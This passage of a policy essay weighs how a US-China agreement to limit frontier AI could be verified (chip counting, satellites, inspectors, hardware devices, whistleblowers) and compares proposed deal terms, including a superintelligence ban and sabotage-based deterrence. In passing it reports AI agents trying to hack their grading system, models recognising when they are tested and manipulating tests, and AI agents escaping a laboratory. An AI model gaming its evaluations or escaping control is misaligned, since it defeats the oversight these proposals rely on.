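| Slower research | Which ideas and experiments researchers are pursuing | Many useful experiments need only a handful of chips |

A limit on training size is the easiest to check because training depends on physical chips. The University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms. Inspectors also need to know only how much computing went into a model, not what it can do.

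*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three problems with testing models before release: ensuring that testers have the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and ensuring that the tests work. Scher and Thiergart wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Technology could help with the first two problems. But the science of testing is young, so two governments might confirm that a test took place as agreed and still not know whether the model is dangerous.

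Researchers have paid less attention to checking bans on certain uses. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concentrates on unauthorised development and leaves banned uses, such as AI in nuclear systems, to future work. Harack and colleagues think that after five years of serious effort, governments could check rules on computing in data centres, but could check rules on AI weapons only to a limited extent. Weapons move around, and armies don't want rivals examining their software. A ban on military uses may therefore be as hard to check as a slowdown in research.

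AI research is hard to check because much of it needs little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the technical improvements behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers worked out about half of these improvements using less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

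Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail at full scale, so researchers sometimes have to test them in large data centres, where inspectors could look for new methods in the training code. Probably only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier of AI, which makes their research easier to monitor. This advantage shrinks as AI systems take over their work, because software is harder to find than a person.

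Scher considers an outright ban on some kinds of research. A promise only to slow that research would be even harder to check, because inspectors would find permitted research everywhere and have to judge whether there was too much of it.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, start with each country declaring its large groups of chips and what it does with them. The other side then has four things to check:

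- The declarations are true.
- The declared work follows the rules.
- The declared data centres do no other large-scale work.
- There are no large undeclared groups of chips.

A cheater will break the agreement where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching a violation at a declared site but only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden site, a careful cheater will use a hidden site and face a 30 percent risk of being caught.

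### How many chips a training run needs

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's law starts to apply. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in training it might average 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. One chip then does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a run at that limit would take about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 chips. At $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use, the chips would cost nearly $1 billion.

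According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts of power, and a site of that size is about the smallest that satellite images reliably reveal. The same arithmetic for other limits gives:

| Size of the run | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Power | Time needed by a site with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 320 | 0.3 megawatts | 3 days |
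| 10²⁵ (the EU's threshold) | 3,200 | 3 megawatts | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ (California's threshold) | 32,000 | 32 megawatts | 9½ months |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 320 megawatts | 8 years |

A site small enough for satellites to miss would need about eight years to break a limit of 10²⁷, which leaves a comfortable margin. At 10²⁶, it would need less than a year, so satellites alone would not be enough. At 10²⁴, it would need three days, and only a nearly complete count of the world's chips would help.

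Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them cap training compute, at levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, so they would require very different amounts of inspection. The real margins are also smaller than those in the table, because chips newer than the H100 do more computation with the same power.

### The methods compared

| Method | Needs the other side's consent? | Readiness | Cost in secrecy |
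|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips through the supply chain | Not for chips made elsewhere, but yes for its own factories | Could start now for new chips | Low: shows who owns chips and where |
| Satellite images | No | Available now | Very low |
| Electricity records | Yes, in practice | Available now | Low |
| Inspectors who count chips | Yes | Could start at once | Fairly low |
| Inspectors who read code and messages | Yes | Needs no new technology | Very high |
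| Security features inside chips | Yes | Probably years away | Low if secure, high if not |
| Devices beside chips | Yes | Months to years | Low if secure, high if not |
| Private checks of training records | Yes | Needs more research and a jointly trusted data centre | Low by design |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Yes, to work well | Could start now | Moderate, less if questions are narrow |
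| Intelligence | No | Already in use | The target has no control over it |

Several of these methods together can be much more likely to expose a violation than any one alone. If three methods each have a 50 percent chance of exposing it and fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 percent.

### Counting chips

Advanced AI chips depend on a handful of companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory these processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and shipping to a registered data centre. This would require help from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, as well as the United States and China.

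China also makes its own AI chips, so it would have to admit inspectors to its factories. Otherwise the count would miss those chips, which export controls encourage Chinese companies to buy.

Chips that already exist are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified data centres holding only 15 percent of the total. Epoch AI concentrated on large sites and used public sources, so governments could probably find more.

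Once a chip is in place, its owner could confirm its location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Scher and Thiergart warn that this works only if a key inside the chip stays secret, which probably requires more secure chips than today's.

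*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classifies this location check as new but not invasive. It also argues that the United States could use export controls to test methods that an international agreement might need later. This seems a sensible start, although Chinese officials might be slow to trust a system first built to keep chips out of China.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses another source of information, the companies that rent out computing power. They could report suspicious customers, as banks report suspicious payments. But a company or army that owns its machines has no provider to report it.

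### Satellites and electricity

Data centres can be recognised from above mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s can fit on about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are very unusual on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite one researcher's image classifier that detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed those below that size.

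A site with 1,000 chips has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites with 10,000 chips if nobody is trying to hide them. But they can't rule out that a state could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They note that intelligence agencies may be able to see more than public researchers can.

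Electricity records can help inspectors choose which sites to check and can help confirm a suspicion that a site houses a data centre. They can't identify a data centre on their own, because metal smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw a large, steady load day and night.

### Inspectors on site

Inspectors could start simply, by counting the chips in a declared data centre, installing cameras and returning to check whether any chips were missing. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) examines in detail how the nuclear inspectorate's methods might apply to AI. Baker and colleagues borrow some of these methods, such as tamper-evident cameras and checks of a building's design for hidden rooms. Inspectors could do all of this without seeing a model or its code.

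It also doesn't show what the chips are doing. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a much more intrusive scheme, whole-lab inspection. The US and China would each place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies, where they could read, but not change, messages, code and records of computer use. The inspectors could then check, without waiting for new technology, whether the companies were following detailed rules, such as limits on AI systems doing AI research by themselves.

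The proposal's weakest argument is that the loss of secrets matters little because laboratories already leak some and states can steal the rest. A company that loses some secrets to spies still has good reason not to hand over the others, and the US government is trying to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. The American companies are ahead, so they would also give away more than they learned.

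Companies may find evaluators from their own country easier to accept, and Amodei has called for governments to require them. But *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) points out that such evaluators solve the problem inside a laboratory but not between rivals. Beijing has little reason to believe an American evaluator whom an American company let in, so it would need to help choose the evaluators or have some way to check their findings.

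### Devices in or beside the chips

Some AI chips already have security features that could help check compliance. "Secure boot" restricts a chip to running approved basic software, which could be made to keep an accurate log of what the chip does. "Confidential computing" lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing that data to each other. In principle, a chip could use these features to certify how a developer trained a model without revealing the model.

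Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough to rely on against a government. Intel counted 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own security features and those of its rival AMD. Design faults often can't be repaired once a chip is made, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Each government would also worry that the other's suppliers had hidden something in the design.

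Devices separate from the AI chips avoid some of these problems. One kind records a sample of the data passing between chips, and another measures the power the chips use. These devices can be simpler than AI chips, both sides can take some of them apart for inspection, and technicians can add some versions to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to log all the data entering and leaving a group of chips even if the two sides don't trust the same processor. This method does not cover undeclared chips.

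Harack and colleagues think that a focused effort might design, build and install separate devices in as little as several months, while Scher and Thiergart expect one version to need up to two years for design and testing alone. Baker and colleagues say the most thorough data recorders would require manufacturers to redesign equipment around the chips. A few months therefore looks like the best case for a simple device. *Article VII*, a commentary by If Anyone Builds It on a draft treaty, argues that inspectors may have to stay on site until the devices are secure.

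A cruder device could limit how much data flows between groups of chips, and inspectors would not need to read any code. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. Such a group could still run a model that answers customers' questions, but thousands of chips linked this way could not efficiently train a large model together.

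Some designs would also stop a chip from working if its owner broke the rules. That would make an agreement easier to enforce, but a government might fear that a rival could switch off its data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Training records that keep their secrets

A developer could prove how it trained a model without handing the model over. One version would work like this:

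1. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals. It gives the other side a short code calculated from each copy, its data and its program. The code reveals nothing useful, but it would no longer match if the developer later changed the files.
2. The other side picks some of the intervals at random.
3. The developer loads the files for those intervals into a neutral data centre that both countries helped to build and guard. Only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", can leave.
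4. Computers there repeat that part of the training and check that they get roughly the same result.
5. Inspectors add up the computing behind all the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done.

Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the work. If a fraction *f* of the intervals is false and they test *n*, the chance of finding at least one false interval is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 5 percent false and 60 tested, that chance is about 95 percent. In a run of 10,000 intervals, 60 is only 0.6 percent. This assumes that a false record always fails when inspectors repeat it, and Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors would need further tests to ensure that it does.

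The final sum can't be exact either. Suppose a data centre has 50,000 H100s, or 4.5 million chip-days over 90 days, and inspectors can account for all but 7 percent of them. The missing 315,000 chip-days are enough for a run of 10²⁵ operations but far too few for one of 10²⁶. Higher limits are therefore easier to check at known sites, as they are at hidden ones.

The need for a neutral data centre is a major obstacle. Scher and Thiergart call computing facilities that both sides trust "a tall order", and in 2025 Harack and colleagues listed a plan for one among the research still needed.

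### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Large AI projects involve many people who might report a violation. OpenAI named 287 of its own contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent. For a team of 20, the chance would be 18 percent.

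A state that planned to cheat would choose loyal people and watch them, so the chance of someone reporting it would be lower than an estimate that treats their decisions as independent. Automation also reduces the number of people who know enough to report it. Whistleblowers are therefore likely to become less useful as AI becomes more dangerous, though people will still have to build and maintain the data centres.

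Governments can encourage people to report violations. Scher points to the US financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Regular private meetings between staff and foreign inspectors would help, but they would need the host government's consent.

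Spying doesn't require consent, and the US and China both already do it. Scher thinks intelligence and whistleblowers are probably the best ways to find secret projects. But a government that learns of a violation from a spy may be unable to share its evidence, so other countries may not believe the accusation.

### Objections to counting chips

NIPP (2026), an American think tank on defence policy, objects to the whole approach, arguing that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology whose development depends on inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. But governments can count computing power and chip factories, and a limit on training size requires counting only computing power. The objection is stronger against bans on particular uses.

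Improvements in training efficiency are a more serious problem. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After two years, a model that once took 32,000 chips for 90 days would take about 3,600 chips for the same time, and satellites would probably miss them. Governments could lower the computing limit to keep up, but runs just above a lower limit need fewer chips and are easier to hide.

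Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can hold back an ability forever. They think verification should be used to monitor the most advanced AI, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. This plan makes sense for hacking, where defenders can use the time to repair software, but it is less reassuring for abilities that have no good defence.

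Inspectors could also miss chips sold before an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of these, or 5 percent of today's stock, might remain unaccounted for after further tracing. If the world's computing power doubled every six months and inspectors tracked all the new chips, the share would fall to 0.3 percent in two years. A cheater would then have little chance of winning a race with the untracked chips. But if the aim is to stop anyone from training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the falling share doesn't help, because a million H100s in one place could still do that many in three days.

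Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart give this as a reason to track chips rather than rely on finding data centres, since a chip counts towards the total wherever it is. Harack and colleagues assumed that spreading the work would be almost no burden to developers, and still thought that governments could check rules on data centres within a few years. Spreading a training run over home computers would take far more machines. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that even if China could enlist 5 to 10 percent of the world's computers, it could not do so secretly.

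Gains made after the main training run are the hardest to control. Developers can make a finished model much more capable by training it further on selected tasks, and a limit on the main run doesn't cover that training. One proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would cap it at 10²³ operations. By the earlier calculation, 32 chips could perform that many operations in 90 days, so no one could enforce the cap from outside.

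AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors inside a company could compare a model's abilities before and after the extra training to see which skills the developer was working on. Scher proposes testing models for improvements that nobody can explain. But testers would need access to the models, and newer models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A country that wants to limit these gains probably has to let foreign inspectors read a great deal.

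### How soon inspectors must find a violation

Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, says that verification should make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, for both countries to prefer to comply. Verification doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to detect cheating early enough for the other side to respond.

Gan shows that checking compliance gets harder during a pause if both countries keep adding chips. In his example, a follower needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years later, because it has more computing power by then. The leader has less time to react, so it needs more monitoring to deter cheating. After about 19 months, the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth.

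The agreement can last about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much, but can't work at all if it costs twice as much. These figures depend on invented values, but they suggest that a pause of several years, like the one in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips.

Governments could start reducing that cost before they agree on any limit. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the US-China AI dialogue to prepare verification measures and having national AI institutes build the technical skills. This work has received little funding so far. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading type of device, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025. That is at most about 1.5 percent of what the chips for the 90-day training run would cost.

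## Proposed terms for an agreement between the United States and China

Many proposals for a US-China agreement are limited in scope, partly because inspection is costly and difficult. The most modest would have specialists compare their testing methods, which requires no inspectors. The most ambitious would stop both countries from training more powerful general models, possibly for decades.

| Proposal | What each side gives | What each side gets | If one side cheats |
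|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of technical practice | Some of its testing and safety methods | Some of the other's | There is little to break, and either can stop |
| Incident notices and joint work against criminals | Prompt, sometimes embarrassing facts | Early warning and fewer attacks | The other stops sharing |
| Warning signs and brakes | The freedom to speed past an agreed danger point | The same limit on its rival | The other speeds up again |
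| Certification of countries | An outside audit of how it regulates AI | Access to members' markets and chips | It loses that access |
| Pacing in return for no throttling | Both give up speed, and Washington holds back a trade weapon | A slower rival, and for China a secure supply of technology | The throttling starts |
| Ban on superintelligence | Large training runs, much AI research and some secrets | The same ban on everyone else | Sanctions, then possibly sabotage |
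| Deterrence without a treaty | Nothing formally, but its data centres stay exposed | A way to stop a rival's bid for dominance | Sabotage |

Just before the September summit, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping slowdown was unlikely but cooperation on the worst risks was possible.

### Comparing methods without bargaining

The Brookings plan of July 2026 is the clearest version of the modest approach. Government specialists from both countries would compare how they test whether models could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, or make errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. They would also compare ways of reducing these risks. Neither country would adopt a safeguard only because the other had promised something in return.

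Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel". The model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Each government already had its own reasons to keep humans in control of a launch, so they only had to negotiate when and how to say so.

If one side lies or shares little, the other wastes some time and gives away the methods it shared. To limit that loss, Singer proposes that neither side explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, and that neither share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could make a model more dangerous.

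Both countries have a reason to take part. China would learn from companies that reach new abilities first. Americans would benefit from safer Chinese models, which anyone can download. MacCarthy and Schonander, who also wrote the Brookings plan, made this argument in May in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026). They cited an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused bioweapons requests less reliably than American models.

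The Brookings plan's agenda excludes export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China's open-weight developers. On each of these, one government badly wants something from the other, and a demand of this kind helped to wreck the 2024 Geneva meeting. The exclusions also mean that the talks can't limit anything. Specialists could work on making open models safer, but nobody could ask a Chinese company not to release one.

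Others want more from the same talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, hopes for agreements that constrain Chinese AI somewhat and American AI modestly. The analyst Paul Triolo wants a crisis mechanism with red lines for activities such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. Brookings considers both proposals premature. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, would probably agree. Asked in October whether arms control was a suitable framework for now, he replied, "The short answer is no," according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). His reasons were that the two countries see the risks differently and that negotiators lack the necessary data.

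### Warnings and work against criminals

Xiao would start with misuse by terrorists and criminals, because both countries have banks and power grids to protect. The two governments could agree on categories of critical infrastructure that deserve special protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. They could also make their labels for AI-generated content compatible and work together against fraud.

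For accidents, Xiao proposes emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and a joint technical group that meets regularly. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests "selective sharing", which would begin with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. The attack on Hugging Face would be a sensible first case, since neither side would have to reveal that it happened.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, also proposes that the two countries tell each other where their major data centres are and what their unreleased models can do. Each could then judge whether its rival was close to something catastrophic. This is a much bigger request, because the United States would be describing abilities that China doesn't have yet. In some of the race models discussed earlier, a hostile laggard takes more risks when it learns that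 it is only slightly behind.

Cheating on any of these terms mostly means withholding information. A government that hides an accident avoids embarrassment and may never be caught. If it is caught, the other government can stop sharing information. That penalty is weak but proportionate, because the other government has not given up any speed in AI development or any security in the meantime.

### Agreed warning signs

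Wagman would have the two governments agree in advance on when to brake. Her warning signs include:

- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research without people
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sharp gains in dangerous biological or hacking abilities
- unusual increases in the use of computing power
- practices that make it much harder for people to see what AI systems are doing

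When the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than the safeguards against it, developers would slow or pause specified kinds of work. Wagman thinks this is more realistic than a permanent speed limit. Neither government would have to accept that today's pace is too fast, and both would lose from an AI system nobody could control.

Someone still has to decide when a sign has appeared. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes leaving this to an international network of AI safety institutes. Developers who exceed a threshold of training computation would undergo audits of their models, security and management, and the institutes could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable. But China doesn't belong to the existing network, and the American institute has no power to pause development. The thresholds in the proposals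 that the paper reviews also range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

The hardest clause to write would specify whose models trigger the obligation to brake. If each country had to brake when its own models showed the signs, the United States would brake first, and China could continue until it drew level, perhaps six to 12 months later. If both had to brake as soon as either country's models showed the signs, China would stop about half a year behind and stay there.

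The United States would lose its lead under the first version, and the second would require China to accept second place. Some of the signs have already appeared. OpenAI's agents tried to hack their grading system in July, so the United States might have to slow down as soon as it signed the first version.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) borrows its design from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country oversees its airlines and airports. It can't punish anyone, but American regulators can bar a country's airlines from the United States if they find that the country falls short of the organization's standards.

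An International AI Organization would audit countries in the same way. To be certified, a country might have to license frontier models (for example, those trained with more than 10²⁴ operations), the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. The ozone treaty similarly restricted trade with non-members.

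Countries often fail to punish treaty violations because each hopes that another will do it. To address this, Trager and colleagues propose making the trade bans a condition of the certificate. Each member would write the bans into its own law, so punishment would happen unless a government acted to prevent it.

Each country's own regulators would inspect its companies, so OpenAI wouldn't have to admit Chinese inspectors. That makes an agreement easier to sign, but each government would have to trust the other's regulators, with only the organization's audits as a check. The scheme also leaves out military AI.

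Neither the United States nor China would clearly qualify for certification today. The United States has no federal licensing law, and China's assessments set no pass mark for most frontier dangers. Other countries could hardly punish them by refusing every product made with American or Chinese AI. Trager and colleagues assumed that the leading AI countries would already be regulating at home, which seemed more likely in 2023 than it does now. They also warn that the strict version could unravel if a key country left. Certification therefore looks more useful for bringing other countries into an existing US-China deal than for pushing the two countries to make one.

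### Second place, chips and trade

A limit on frontier AI usually preserves the ranking of countries at the time it takes effect. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten throttling. Throttling would mean cutting off the trade that China's AI industry depends on, above all in chips. The United States would drop the threat in return for pacing by both countries.

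In the two-country game described earlier, a laggard that can expect 20 percent of the prize prefers matched restraint only when *L*, the value of everything else it would lose in a catastrophe, is above 700. If such a threat meant that the laggard would also lose 20 in trade by racing, the threshold would fall to 500. A deal that raised its share of the prize from 20 to 40 percent would have the same effect. Unlike with the deal, the United States gives up nothing if the threat works, but if China refuses, Washington has to start a trade war or admit that it was bluffing.

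China can also restrict exports. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that China has reduced its dependence on the American market and has withheld critical minerals and magnets from the United States. In the truce of October 2025, Beijing paused its broadest controls on such minerals, and Washington withdrew a rule that would have extended American export controls to the subsidiaries of restricted companies. An American threat might simply lead to another deal like this one, without any limits on AI.

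Permission to buy more chips may not be much of a reward, either, because Beijing has held back even from the H200s that Washington now lets Chinese companies buy. In May, The Washington Times reported that Nvidia had not yet completed a sale. The newest chips and the machines for making them would probably tempt Beijing more.

Singer and other Carnegie scholars oppose such a trade. Singer says the United States should reject "chips for safety" and calls a grand bargain on AI neither realistic nor desirable. He thinks Chinese experts now take the extreme risks seriously for their own reasons. If so, the United States does not need to offer China chips in return for addressing them.

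Other good arguments support his side. China can drop a safety promise after the chips arrive, and the supplier can't take them back. Trading chips for safeguards would also give China a reason to delay safeguards it might have adopted anyway. These objections are weaker if China rents computing power in data centres abroad, because the supplier can cut off access, but Beijing would dislike that dependence.

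Xiao shares Singer's preference for practical work but sees American pressure as part of the problem. After the release of Kimi K3, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry complained of "AI hegemonism". Xiao fears that such exchanges could undermine the dialogue, and that two governments that deeply distrust each other might mistake a technical failure for an attack. Xiao therefore argues that both sides should avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before they meet. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not setting out a clear agenda of its own.

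Xiao advises against threats like Salib's. The evidence so far slightly favours Salib, since the September talks went ahead despite the talk of sanctions. But those talks produced only an exchange of views and an incident channel, and China might react very differently to a threat that came with a demand to slow down.

The disagreement is partly about what kind of agreement each author wants. Singer and Xiao are right that countries can share testing methods without a bribe or a threat, because each gains from doing so whatever the other does. That reasoning doesn't extend to a slowdown, which each country may want only if the other slows down too. China will agree to one only if something changes what it expects to lose by refusing or gain by agreeing. Fear could change that, and Leicht and Singer think China's position may shift as its companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in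 their own models. Until then, the modest proposals leave the problem Salib identified unsolved, and American trade pressure is probably too weak to solve it.

Washington hasn't decided how to use its controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, describes a choice between bargaining over them with China and enforcing them robustly, and predicts something in between. A control gives Washington leverage only if keeping it depends on what China does. If Washington would keep it whatever China promised, as Amodei seems to want, the control may preserve the American lead, but Washington can't trade it for an agreement.

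Another approach would make coming second in AI less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could credibly promise not to use a decisive AI advantage to trample its rivals. It concludes that this would be very hard if its rivals were sure that the United States would gain such an advantage and want to use it, but more promising if they were unsure.

Chinese officials and experts have reasons to be wary. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how the United States and the Soviet Union slowly built up nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

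### A ban on superintelligence

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), offers China a different answer to the problem of coming second, because no country would come first. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars. The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge.

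The limit is very strict. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to be in a monitored facility. By the earlier arithmetic for training runs, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

But if training keeps getting more efficient at the rate assumed earlier, in two years the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in less than seven months. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or undermine inspection, and this ban is its most controversial term.

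Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead, some secrets and a great deal of commercial value. In return, it would avoid a disaster that they think would probably kill everyone. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify these losses. Even if both countries paused, they might gain only a couple of years before someone else caught up, so nearly every country would eventually have to join the treaty.

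Members would first use diplomacy and sanctions against a member that cheated or a country outside the agreement. If those failed, they could take further steps to disrupt that country's AI project. The ban would end only after researchers had years of success in aligning AI and the world had strong controls on misuse. A government that doubts the danger has no reason to sign such a treaty, and the authors accept that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025. They propose starting in stages, with confidence-building and transparency first.

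The draft also requires governments to track AI researchers and concentrate chips in monitored places, powers that an authoritarian state could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that leaving superintelligence to a few company leaders would concentrate power far more. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it isn't, people would live under the extra surveillance for decades to prevent something that might not have happened anyway.

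Plan A, the AI Futures Project's recommendation, is less severe. Under it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause AI development at the level of the best human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. Inspectors count chips, all training takes place in audited data centres, and each country opens its research to the other. Research on aligning and controlling AI continues throughout.

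That last term may help to hold the agreement together. In Gan's example of a pause that becomes too expensive to police after about 19 months, a verified promise by both countries to do more safety research extends the pause to 25.5 months. The research makes cooperation more valuable to both countries and cheating less tempting. But Plan A's pause would have to last more than twice that long.

### Sabotage in place of a treaty

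In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue that a moratorium would fail. Military planners want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and without verification each side would suspect the other and continue in secret. The paper proposes relying instead on each country's ability to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects.

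They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seems close to a superintelligence, its rivals face disaster whether it controls the system or loses control of it, so they have a strong motive to stop the project. They could begin with spying and move on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. They could then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply and, in the extreme case, missile strikes. A country that expects this has little reason to try for dominance.

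Neither government has to sign anything. China doesn't have to accept second place, because it could stop the United States from turning a lead into domination. Hendrycks and colleagues say this situation already exists. Large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as building on the surface and cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

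Sabotage would work best against one enormous project in a known place, and much less well against research spread over many small groups of chips. *Against racing to AGI* supports deterrence in some circumstances but predicts that it would slow AI rather than stop it permanently, and warns that an attack could lead to war. If developers made their systems resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat, and deterrence that relied on them would be dangerously unstable.

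The accidents of 2026 raise another objection to MAIM. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and damaged a Chinese data centre, Beijing might mistake the accident for American sabotage. MAIM would make that mistake more likely and more serious, so it would need an incident channel at least as much as a treaty would.

MAIM would also need a good deal of agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to make clear what it would attack and when, put data centres far from cities, accept some inspection and avoid fortifying its projects. They cite the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences as a precedent. Deterrence and a treaty therefore overlap, since MIRI's draft allows disruption as a last resort and MAIM works better with negotiated rules.

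### Promises that depend on each other

Under a conditional commitment, a country binds itself now to slow down later, if and when its rival is bound too. This avoids the situation that opponents of moving first usually imagine, in which a country slows down and hopes its rival will follow.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that a conditional commitment can overcome a prisoner's dilemma that an unconditional one can't. In the two-country game with *L* at 200, if the United States promises restraint unconditionally, China gets 50 for holding back and 70 for racing alone, so it races. If the United States promises restraint only if China is bound as well, China gets 50 for joining and 12.5 for refusing, because both countries then race, so it joins.

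This assumes that a country can't join and then cheat. Suppose a country that cheats gets 70 if it escapes detection, but ends up in a race worth 12.5 if the other side catches it in time. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below about 35 percent. The condition must therefore be something each side can check, such as the presence of inspectors in the largest data centres, rather than a general promise to develop AI responsibly.

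In the same way, some American states have promised to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have made the same promise. This means no state risks wasting its votes by joining early. Two countries that each promise to act after the other could wait forever, so an AI agreement would also need a shared date, after both have ratified it, when both countries' limits take effect.

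The Center for American Progress makes the related point that pacing requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. Conditional commitments don't create that interest, as Europe found with its conditional offer of a carbon tax in 1992. They protect the country that makes the offer, which answers the objection to moving first, but they can't make the offer attractive to a rival that would rather race.

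Sheehan's approach, safety in parallel, rules out restraint that depends on what the other side does, as Brookings explains it. This keeps the talks simple and suits measures that each country would adopt anyway. But when each country prefers restraint only if the other matches it, an agreement is possible only if each side's restraint is conditional on the other's.

### What each country would need at home first

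A government can't offer a conditional promise unless it can keep its own half. The requirements grow with the ambition of the agreement:

| Promise to the other country | What the government must be able to do | United States, December 2026 | China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
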